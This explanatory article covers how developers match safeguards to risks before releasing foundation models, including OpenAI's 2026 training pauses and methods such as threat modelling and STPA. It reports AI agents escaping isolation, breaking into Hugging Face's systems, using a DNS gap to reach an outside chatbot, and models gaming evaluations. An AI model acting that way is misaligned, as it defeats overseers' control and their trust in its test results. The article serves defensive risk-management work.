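# Matching safeguards to identified risks before a foundation model is released

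## What a foundation model release is and what safeguards are

A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trains on a large and varied body of data so that people can use it for many purposes. The best-known examples are the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, but others generate images or video, or control robots. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) describes such models as starting points from which others build more specialised systems. Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the team that built it, whether they are colleagues in the same organisation or the general public. Safeguards are measures that make harm from the model less likely or less severe.

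Safeguards are hard to choose because foundation models have so many uses. The same model may draft a job advert, explain a drug interaction and find a flaw in a company's software. Its developer cannot list every use in advance, and the harms that could follow have little in common.

### How a developer makes a model

Nearly all current foundation models are neural networks, which are very large collections of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Training adjusts the weights, and the trained weights determine most of what the model can do. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement.

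The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. In pretraining, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, including any dangerous knowledge in the data. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. The developer may train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that aims to make the model safer, for instance by rewarding it for refusing to help with a weapon.

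Fine-tuning means any further training after the first stage, and people other than the developer can do it. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a language community might adapt one to a language that the original data barely covered. Bengio and colleagues report that people with the weights can also undo a model's safety fine-tuning by training it again on other examples.

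A finished product contains more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. Safety training changes the model's weights, so its effects are copied with them. Safeguards such as filters, account checks and usage monitoring are in the software around the model, and a person who downloads the weights can leave that software out.

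### Release as a range

Developers have options between fully open and fully closed release, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the common framing of a choice between the two a false dichotomy. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguished six levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can access to models whose weights, code and training data are all public. For choosing safeguards, the relevant difference between these options is how much control the developer keeps.

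| Release option | What the developer can observe | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff activity, if the company records it | The model and all the software around it | Access, at once |
| Limited testers | Requests and answers, but not shared logins or screens | The same, as long as the model stays on its servers | Any tester's access, but not a copy of the weights already handed over |
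| Hosted access | Requests, answers and patterns of account activity | The model, its filters and its usage limits, for every user together | A feature, an account or the whole model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | All of that, plus the examples customers train on | The same, though each customised version may need its own check | A customised version or the fine-tuning service |
| Downloadable weights | Very little of how people use the model | Only later versions, which users may ignore | The official download, but no existing copies |

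Internal use exposes people and computer systems to a model before its release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed, during limited use by staff, in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and then restored limited access. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about external releases, although the most advanced systems often go to staff first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) does set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, beginning with sandboxes, isolated computing environments that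 limit what a model can reach.

Limited release gives developers time to study a model while few people have it. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and researched possible harms between releases. This approach depends on the weights not spreading beyond the people given access. Stability AI planned something similar in 2022 for its image generator Stable Diffusion, with hosted access first and the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman considers it unreliable to restrict downloads to approved users, since they can pass the files on, but grants that the restriction is still a barrier.

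With hosted access, users send requests to the developer's servers and never possess the model. They can use a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the requests. The developer can track accounts, slow down suspicious ones and fix a weak filter for all users at once. Partnership on AI distinguishes three ways to limit or withdraw a model: restricting it to fewer uses, suspending it while the developer fixes a problem, and retiring it permanently. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives led to the removal of earlier versions of Fable and Mythos, the AI company Anthropic's most powerful models. Hosting alone does not make a model safe, because some attacks require only the ability to send it requests.

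Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer supplies examples, and the developer trains a customised version on them and keeps the weights on its own servers. The examples could also weaken the model's safety training, but the developer can inspect both the examples and the customised version.

Making a model's weights downloadable is the biggest step in the range of release options, because the developer loses control of the model. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. Downloadable weights also have benefits, since researchers can study the model closely and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Many people call such models "open source", but that term usually implies more,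 such as published training code and a permissive licence. Meta's Llama models, for example, have downloadable weights but restrictive licence terms.

A developer can move from hosted access to downloadable weights but not back, so the order of release matters. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommends small-scale or reversible deployment before large-scale or irreversible deployment, so that a company can notice harm while it can still respond.

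### Hazard, scenario, risk and safeguard

A garden swimming pool illustrates the basic terms. The deep water is a hazard, something with the potential to cause harm. A risk scenario is a path from that hazard to an injury: the back door is open, a parent takes a phone call, and a two-year-old walks out and falls in. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so the same pool poses a greater risk at a house with toddlers. A fence with a self-closing gate is a safeguard that lowers the probability, and having an adult nearby who can resuscitate a child lowers the severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains despite these safeguards, for example because somebody may prop the gate open.

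The fence does not protect a swimmer from electrocution by a faulty pump. It addresses only one scenario, and the owner needs an electrician to fix the pump.

Ziosi and colleagues give a comparable scenario for AI. A moderately resourced criminal group uses a model to collect email addresses at small firms, write convincing messages and generate ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The hazard is the model's skill at writing code and prose. The risk depends on how many more attacks succeed because of the model and how much they cost the firms.

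Their paper also sets out five stages of risk management, drawn from international standards that other industries already use:

1. Planning fixes the scope of the work, including intended uses and foreseeable misuse, and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable.
2. Identification finds the sources of risk, the events that could follow, the controls already in place and the possible consequences.
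3. Analysis gathers evidence on how likely and how severe those consequences are.
4. Evaluation compares the results with the criteria from the planning stage.
5. Mitigation, which here means applying safeguards, reduces any risk that exceeds the criteria.

After adding a safeguard, the developer assesses the residual risk. If it is still too high, the developer can add more safeguards and reassess, halt the deployment, or recall the model, though only a developer that still controls the weights can fully recall it. It is better to set the criteria for acceptable risk before testing, because a company that has already seen its results can choose criteria that its model meets.

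Safety standards also rank safeguards, putting safe design first, then guards, then warnings and instructions. For the pool, that means making it shallow before relying on a fence, and building a fence before relying on a sign. Design comes first because its properties tend to last, whereas guards can fail and people ignore instructions. Ziosi and colleagues arrange AI safeguards in a similar order, from the training data through the model and the system to the surrounding society, but doubt that the ranking fully applies to AI. For example, filtering the training data may prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects but fail to remove a simpler tendency such as toxic language.

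### What it means to match a safeguard to a risk

Suppose a developer relies on a single safeguard, a refusal filter that checks every request and blocks the ones that look dangerous. This makes sense for weapons advice, because a request for help growing a pathogen is often recognizable, one success could be catastrophic, and most users lose nothing when the filter blocks it.

Safeguards against misuse also affect some legitimate users, such as biologists and security researchers, who ask similar questions for good reasons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one approach, in which safeguards vary with both the topic and the user. When a query to Fable 5 touches certain topics, a less capable model replies instead. Anthropic set these safeguards conservatively and acknowledged that they sometimes catch harmless requests, though they trigger in fewer than 5%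 of sessions on average. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. By version 5.2, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for the less restricted model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A recruiter might ask a model to rank forty job applicants. The request contains nothing for a filter to catch. Each ranking may look sensible on its own, and the bias appears only when someone compares many of them, for instance by submitting the same CV under different names. Blocking every question about hiring would remove a legitimate use without making the model any fairer. Developers can help address the bias by running such comparisons, training the model further if they reveal a problem, and giving clear instructions to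 firms that build hiring software. Human review can also help, but less than one might expect, because people tend to trust an AI system more than they should, as Bengio and colleagues note.

Invented medical facts need a different safeguard. A parent might ask for the right dose of a children's medicine and get a confident but wrong number from the model. The request is legitimate, and a filter on medical topics would block correct answers along with false ones. The developer needs to make the answers more accurate, perhaps by having the system check a reliable reference before it replies, and to train the model to indicate when it lacks a reliable answer. An app that gives medical advice could also refer doubtful cases to a pharmacist.

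Matching safeguards to risks takes more work than adding a single filter, because each safeguard needs its own evidence that it works. That evidence is easier to get for some harms than for others. Ziosi and colleagues point out that discrimination is hard to express as a clear estimate, and that no relevant historical data exist for loss of control over an AI system.

### From voluntary commitments to safety frameworks

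The practice of tying safeguards to risks before release took its present form in 2023. In July, many leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to test their models, share information, secure weights, receive reports of vulnerabilities, label AI-generated material and research risks. In October, days before the first international AI Safety Summit, the UK government published a survey of emerging practice that covered these six areas and added three more: monitoring for misuse, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling". Under the last of these, a company would define in advance the levels of risk it would not accept, commit to specific safeguards at each level, reassess the remaining risk once those safeguards were in place, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The survey presented these practices as a menu of options, not as requirements.

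At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, the policies that put this logic into writing. A few companies already had one, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated theirs in 2025. Under a typical clause, a company must add stronger security and monitoring if its model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, though the exact thresholds differ between companies. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour. Only a minority deal with unlawful discrimination, so most frameworks don't address the recruiter's problem. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, from August 2026, reports that OpenAI regards its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as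 obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. Laws have begun to address some of the same issues, and OpenAI (2026) now publishes a second document that relates its safety practices to legal requirements in California and the European Union.

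## Whether safeguards must be in place before release

Safety frameworks already call for safeguards to be in place before release for a few extreme dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of these frameworks by METR, a research group that tests AI models, identifies a recurring promise to halt development if a worrying ability emerges before the measures to contain it are ready. People disagree about whether safeguards should come before release for every model and every risk.

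Some argue that developers should withhold a model until they have shown that its safeguards work. Others argue that developers should release it cautiously, watch what happens and fix problems as they arise. Both sides accept some testing before release, and even OpenAI, a prominent defender of learning from real-world use, calls such testing essential. They disagree about how much developers must show first, and whether developers must prove safety or critics must prove danger.

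### The case for safeguards first

Safeguards against grave harm should be in place before release, because some of that harm is permanent. A company can withdraw a hosted model in minutes, but it cannot retrieve medical records that a thief has already copied, or revive a child who died from the wrong dose of a medicine. A safeguard added a month after release protects only the people who come later. Most of a language model's mistakes are far less serious, such as a wrong date in a summary that wastes a few minutes. Demanding the same proof for every fault would delay useful products over minor problems, which is a good objection to a uniform rule but not to requiring safeguards where the harm is grave.

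The people harmed by a release may also have had no say in it. Someone who tries a new chatbot accepts some risk that it will behave badly, but a patient whose operation is cancelled because criminals have locked the hospital's computers never agreed to any risk and may never have used AI. The developer earns money from an early release and suffers little of the harm, so it has an incentive to underestimate the risk. But delay can also hurt people who had no say. The same patient would have been better off if the hospital's technicians had used the model to find the security flaw before the criminals did. The lack of consent is therefore a stronger reason to give outsiders a voice in the decision than to delay release.

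Some misuse goes unnoticed, because fraudsters do not report that a model helped them and a convincing scam email does not show which software wrote it. The developer of a hosted model can look for suspicious patterns across accounts, but it sees only the part of a plan that involves its own model. A criminal may write the messages with one company's model and the malicious code with another's. Tests before release can also miss misuse, since testers have to guess what criminals will try. Monitoring can correct some of those guesses, but only if it is running when the first users arrive, so it is one of the safeguards a developer needs before release.

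People who want safeguards in place before release also point to how other hazardous products are regulated. *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examines what AI regulators could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA classifies drugs and medical devices by risk and requires more testing for riskier and more novel ones. A company agrees on a test plan with the agency, then must pass a series of approval gates by demonstrating safety and effectiveness before it may test the product on people or sell it. The agency can inspect the company's data at will, and the company must report later failures to a central registry.

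After interviewing 20 experts and reviewing the literature, the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that foundation models are more novel than the devices in the FDA's highest risk class, at least as complex, and could pose risks just as severe. A single fault can spread to every service built on the model. The institute recommended that regulators require approval before a foundation model goes on the market, with the burden of proof on the developer.

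The comparison with medical devices is weakest on range of uses. A heart valve has one function, and doctors can follow the patients who receive it, but no trial group can represent everything people might ask of a foundation model. The institute acknowledges that the FDA mainly assesses products in narrow contexts, that high compliance costs could favour large companies, and that regulators might come to depend on the industry's expertise. It therefore wants monitoring after sale as well. The FDA's procedure also partly supports the other side of the dispute. Drug companies test a new medicine on small groups of people before selling it widely because laboratory work cannot fully show its effects on the human body.

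Aviation and nuclear power offer a comparison that depends less on trials. Companies in those industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* recommends them for AI, in both self-regulation and government regulation. A safety case can use many kinds of evidence, which suits a product with many uses. But it is only as strong as that evidence, and engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands large neural networks.

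### The case against a general rule

OpenAI follows an approach it calls iterative deployment, in which it gives a model to a few people, watches closely, fixes what fails and then widens access. Its best evidence for this approach is the long-running model that misbehaved during limited staff use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never perfectly match real ones. The company later replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had gone wrong, with new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

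Tests before release have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Waiting for a clean result may therefore add little safety, even if it makes the developer more confident.

OpenAI, however, had safeguards in place before its trial began. The users were its own staff, and the company monitored them and could cut off their access. The trial is therefore good evidence for starting small, but it gives little support for releasing a model widely and adding protection later. OpenAI, which sells access to its models, also ran and judged the replay itself. Learning from failure is also a bad method when a single failure could be catastrophic, as when a weak filter could lead to an epidemic.

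A second drawback of waiting is that people go without something useful. This is clearest in computer security, where defenders and attackers want much the same help from a model. OpenAI concedes that no system can guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse without severely hurting defensive work. In an April 2026 plan, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest cyber abilities to a few selected organisations.

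But a developer can use trusted access, giving vetted defenders abilities that it withholds from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This delivers much of the benefit while the developer works on safeguards for everyone else. Small firms and volunteers who maintain free software may still wait the longest for access, and they often have the least protection. How much harm the delay does depends on how long it lasts and how many defenders get early access.

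Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more basic objection in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Whether an output is harmful often depends on circumstances the model cannot observe. A legitimate email from a bank asking a customer to update their details may have the same wording as a fraudulent one from an impostor, so no amount of work on the model before release will separate the two. The Ada Lovelace Institute agrees that risk depends on the setting, the users' competence and whether people can choose to avoid the system.

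This is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe for all purposes, but a weaker one against requiring safeguards before release. Some outputs, such as practical help for a novice trying to grow a deadly pathogen, are dangerous in nearly every setting. The developer also chooses part of the setting when it decides who gets access and which tools the model can use. For high-risk uses, the institute proposes an additional approval gate for the finished application, where reviewers can see how people will use the model.

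Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Rules written too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. If a 2023 law had required every developer to block a fixed list of dangerous phrases, companies would still be maintaining that list today, even though a model that can hack autonomously could do so without its user typing any of those phrases. OpenAI's framework from that year aged badly, and a law is far harder to replace than a company's framework.

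The dilemma describes a danger in both acting early and waiting, although it is sometimes used as an argument for waiting. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards without waiting for proof of the danger. If the fear turns out to be exaggerated, they can relax those safeguards. Laws can keep some of this flexibility by requiring evidence that a safeguard works, without prescribing the technique, and by setting a review date. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, similarly favours agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening the rules with experience.

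### Four questions about a particular release

These arguments reach different conclusions because they concern different kinds of release. Four questions help show which arguments apply: how severe the harm could be, whether the developer can undo the release, how quickly anyone would notice the harm, and whether society could use a delay to prepare. The last question is easy to overlook, but a delay does little good if everyone is just as exposed when it ends.

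In the first of three example releases, a local council uses a hosted model to summarise notes about elderly residents, and the summaries make women's needs sound milder than men's. The second is a hosted model with strong hacking skills, such as OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In the third, which is hypothetical, a developer puts the weights of a model with the same skills online for anyone to download.

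| | Biased summariser | Cyber-capable hosted model | Downloadable model with the same skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe? | Serious for residents who lose care | Could shut down hospitals or power supplies | The same, with fewer barriers to misuse |
| Can the developer undo it? | Yes, and the council can review its decisions | It can end access, but not reverse thefts or damage | No |
| How fast would anyone notice? | Slowly, because each summary looks sensible | Sometimes quickly from the requests, sometimes only after an attack | Probably only after an attack |
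| Can society use a delay? | Very little | Yes, by repairing software | Yes, but only for software that somebody still maintains |

For the summariser, the slow discovery of bias matters most. No single summary reveals the bias, just as no single ranking of job applicants does, so the council could give women too little help for years. Learning from use is therefore not enough, even though the harm is moderate and the developer can correct the model. An easy test, similar to the one with identical CVs, is to summarise the same notes twice, changing only the resident's sex. The developer or the council should do this before the tool affects anyone's care, then start with a few teams and keep checking. Holding the model back for another six months would not help, because the public cannot prepare for a biased summary.

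A delay is much more valuable for the cyber-capable hosted model. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI could give defenders an advantage over attackers. If security teams get the model first, they can find and repair flaws before the public, including criminals, can use it to search for them. OpenAI and Anthropic roughly followed this course in 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported OpenAI's delay, and later that month Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described both companies releasing models first to selected partners. The filters, account checks and monitoring also need to be ready before general access, because shutting off an attacker's access does not undo the attack.

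This delay becomes less valuable over time. As OpenAI points out, attackers do not need the most advanced model to cause harm, and other developers may soon release models with similar capabilities. Waiting a few months gives defenders time to work, but waiting indefinitely may leave them with weaker tools than attackers have.

Making the weights downloadable changes the answer even though the model's skills are the same, because the developer cannot enforce new safeguards after publication. A delay cannot protect everyone either, because many organisations run old equipment whose makers no longer issue fixes. The developer therefore needs evidence before publication that covers what people could do with the model after removing its safety training. If it cannot show that the danger is acceptable under those conditions, it can keep the model hosted and reconsider later. Whether the danger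 is acceptable also depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do without it.

A release calls for strong proof of safety in advance when the model could cause severe harm and there would be little chance to notice or stop that harm afterwards. Irreversibility alone does not make a downloadable model dangerous. The release of a small model that translates recipes is just as permanent, but the worst likely outcome is a spoiled meal, so demanding months of security work would be unreasonable.

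### Danger before the public release

A model that can act on computers may cause harm during training or testing, before its developer has finished making it safe. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI acknowledges. Much of the dispute over pre-release safeguards assumes that a model becomes dangerous when the public gets it, which is no longer a safe assumption.

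The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra might be at the critical level for cybersecurity. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

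*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. The company used the time to strengthen the isolation of its research systems and to extend its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Forlini found it difficult to say whether the new measures were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of what had gone wrong. The company published a report eight days later.

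*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes an incident on 20 September that gave the new measures an early test. During a training exercise that involved searching, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours.

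Detection was fast, but staff responded slowly. Under the August rules, they were supposed to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top priority, they missed the limit by a wide margin. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added barriers in two independent layers of its systems. It told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

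Before the pause ended, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring evidence earlier, by making developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). It treated full safety cases as a long-term aim, and accepted that they are hard to write as rigorously as those for aircraft or reactors because new behaviour appears at each level of ability.

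The three stages that OpenAI set out in November have a safety review between them. 日本時事新聞 gives the details:

- **Research.** OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, because it does not yet trust their training alone to prevent harm. Its strongest models keep trying to break through the barriers, so that staff can find weaknesses. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
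- **Staff use.** A model that passes the first review may gain access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this as a large change in the danger. It tests beforehand whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can follow what it is doing, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work. Filters against cyber and biological misuse are already running at this stage.
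- **Public release.** The model now meets people who will deliberately try to misuse it. OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks, reviews the alerts from staff use, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. After release it also investigates suspicious users across several accounts.

The 35-second stop would not by itself have fixed the slow response in September, because the 35 seconds begin only after somebody decides to give the order. OpenAI also stops a model automatically if monitoring detects that it has reached the internet during research, so in the clearest cases nobody has to make that decision.

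This arrangement draws on both sides of the dispute. Staff can find failures that earlier tests missed, as supporters of iterative deployment want, but the model must pass a review before staff use it. The stages suit hosted models best, because a developer of downloadable models can copy the first two but can attempt the third only once.

The effect of the reviews also depends on whether the company is willing to act on them. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions. In August the US government was still working out how to evaluate models before release, and Axios reported that companies did not know how long a review would take or who would carry it out.

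## How to identify the risks of a model

Work on safeguards begins with a search for possible harms, because reviewers can only judge the risks reported to them. The search team records its findings in a risk register, a list it updates as the model develops. Ziosi and colleagues want the register to include the search's scope, assumptions and methods, along with a history of changes. Outsiders can then see where the team did and did not look.

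Some methods need only a description of the planned model, so a team can start long before training ends.

### Lists and forecasts

The easiest place to start is a taxonomy, an organised list of known risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines existing lists into one database, which by March 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It sorts the risks into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and 24 subdomains. It also classifies each risk by whether a person or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is deliberate, and whether it arises before or after deployment.

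The team uses a short description of the model (what it can produce, who will have access, which tools it can use) to go through the subdomains one at a time. For each, it writes down how the model could contribute to the harm, or why it could not. The maker of an image generator might need only a sentence to explain why the model could not contribute to cyberattacks. The entry on fraud would be longer, because someone could use a fake photograph of a dented car to support an insurance claim.

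Checking all 24 subdomains is worthwhile because the average framework in the database covers only eight, and only 7% of frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting. However, only 13% of the database's classified risks arise before deployment, so it offers less help with accidents during training, like those OpenAI had in 2026. It also leaves out likelihood, severity and the ways risks combine. Slattery and colleagues excluded single-sector lists, so the developer of a medical model would need to consult medical lists separately.

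A taxonomy can also create a false sense of completeness, a warning that Ziosi and colleagues repeat from earlier research. A team that has considered every subdomain still has to identify the specific risks of its model.

Before training, the team can forecast which dangerous abilities the next model is likely to have. It bases the forecast on the results of earlier models, the planned amounts of data and computing power, and scaling laws, which are measured relationships between such resources and a model's performance. The team estimates a rough date or probability for each ability, which may give it enough time to write tests or hire experts such as virologists. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate when they will have a model that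 exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached.

Forecasts of a model's overall performance tend to be better than forecasts of a particular skill, and Ziosi and colleagues think AI abilities are still difficult to predict robustly. A forecast also covers only what the developer plans. If a product team later connects the model to a web browser, people can do things with it that nobody forecast.

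### From a heading to written scenarios

In threat modelling, the team turns a risk heading into scenarios by asking who would want to cause the harm and how they would do it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) uses the term for paths to harm that usually involve an adversary. The team brings its headings and forecasts to specialists who know how attackers work, including routine steps, such as moving stolen money, that a computer scientist might forget.

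"Cyber misuse" is too broad to treat as one risk, because it covers both a teenager guessing passwords and a government shutting down a power grid, and no single test or safeguard would suit both. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) divided it by actor, target and method of attack. They ranked actors on a five-level scale, from hobbyists to the most important operations of the most capable states, and took targets from American and British lists of critical sectors. They first took methods from a list based on real attempts to use AI in attacks, but found that an entry such as "phishing" (tricking people with fake messages) described only one step, so they defined whole attacks with help from security experts.

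Combining actors, targets and methods gives far too many possibilities to study, so Murray and colleagues narrowed them to nine scenarios. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past and dropped near-duplicates, unrealistic combinations such as a hobbyist attacking critical infrastructure, and attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference.

To write out the steps, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 goals, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. They generally included a goal as a step only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. Here are three of the nine, with illustrative details about the people and the targets:

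| | Invoice fraud | Ransomware at a small firm | Sabotage of a waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | An amateur working alone | A criminal group | A state's hacking unit |
| Skill and resources | Cannot program; has a laptop, a few hundred euros and a list of email addresses | About ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and servers ready for attacks | Full-time specialists, some of whom know industrial equipment, with a year to prepare |
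| Steps to complete | Find out who pays the firm's bills; write to them as the boss; answer their questions; get the payment; move the money before the bank reacts | Find a flaw in software the firm exposes to the internet; break in; spread to other machines; copy the files; lock them; demand a ransom | Enter the office network; stay hidden; cross to the computers that run the pumps; learn how they work; send damaging commands |
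| Where the model helps | Writing as the boss, in a language the fraudster barely speaks | Finding the flaw and writing the code that exploits it | Making sense of unfamiliar equipment and writing the commands |
| Harm | The firm loses €40,000 | The firm closes for weeks and its customers' data leak | A town has no safe tap water for days |

The criminal group's team size, time and budget match those in the Code of Practice's definition of an outside attacker who does not work for a state. This level of detail helps the developer decide what to test. A score for finding software flaws is relevant to the ransomware scenario but almost irrelevant to invoice fraud, where the model contributes fluent and persuasive writing. A team that cannot fill in the row about where the model helps has not yet identified a risk from its model.

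The table also deliberately includes both an amateur and a government. Safety frameworks often focus on the help AI gives novices, but in Murray and colleagues' tentative estimates, AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse.

Murray and colleagues narrowed the list by favouring common attacks, which makes new kinds of attack easy to miss. They also dropped attacks in which AI should make little difference, which means guessing a result before testing it. A team can limit both problems by keeping the rejected scenarios, with the reasons, and reopening them if a test result is unexpected. For simplicity, they measured all harm in dollars, while acknowledging that cyberattacks can kill people. A developer that does the same should at least note which scenarios threaten lives, because a dollar figure poorly describes the harm to a patient whose surgery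 is cancelled.

### Hazard analysis from engineering

Threat modelling focuses on people who intend harm, so it will probably miss accidents, such as a chatbot giving a parent the wrong dose for a children's medicine. Engineers have methods that cover both accidents and attacks.

A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards through its causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the nuclear industry uses the method to work out why whole systems fail. Suppose the accident is that a child receives ten times the right dose of a medicine. This happens if a chatbot gives the wrong number and the parent does not check it against the packet, so the analyst joins these two causes with an AND gate. The model may have invented the number, relied on a page about a stronger version of the medicine, or misplaced a decimal point. Any one of these is enough to produce the wrong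 number, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate.

The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the accident. In this tree, each includes the parent's failure to check the packet. The packet is therefore an important protection, and it would be dangerous for the developer to advertise the chatbot as a replacement for it.

An event tree runs in the other direction. It starts with the wrong number on the screen and branches at each later protection, depending on whether the parent checks the packet, a pharmacist notices, or anyone recognises the symptoms in time. A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees, with the dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst draws each safeguard as a bar across the lines it would interrupt, which makes lines with no safeguard easy to spot.

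Tree diagrams suit a system whose parts the analyst can list. Murray and colleagues considered using attack trees, which show the steps open to an attacker, for a typical company network. They rejected this approach because real networks differ too much, data about particular set-ups are scarce, and experts would have had to supply too many estimates.

Trees can also miss accidents in which every part works as intended but the parts interact badly. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for those. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

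1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. It maps who or what controls each process, whether a person, a program or an AI agent, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. It takes every control action on the map and asks how that action could be unsafe.
4. It works out what could cause each unsafe action.

The third stage is the most distinctive, because the team asks the same four questions about every action. These questions can identify failures that don't require a broken component. Take an order to stop a training run, like the one OpenAI's staff gave in September 2026. Could nobody give the order, even though the model has reached the internet? Could the order itself do harm, for instance by switching off the monitoring software along with the model? Could it come too late, as it arguably did in September? Could the stop be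 too short, so that training resumes before anyone has repaired the gap?

STPA takes time, though perhaps less than developers fear. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial concerned the reliability of ordinary software, so it is only indirect evidence for AI. Mylius also found that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

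Each company's map also covers only its own models, so a criminal who splits the work between two companies' models would be hard to find on either map.

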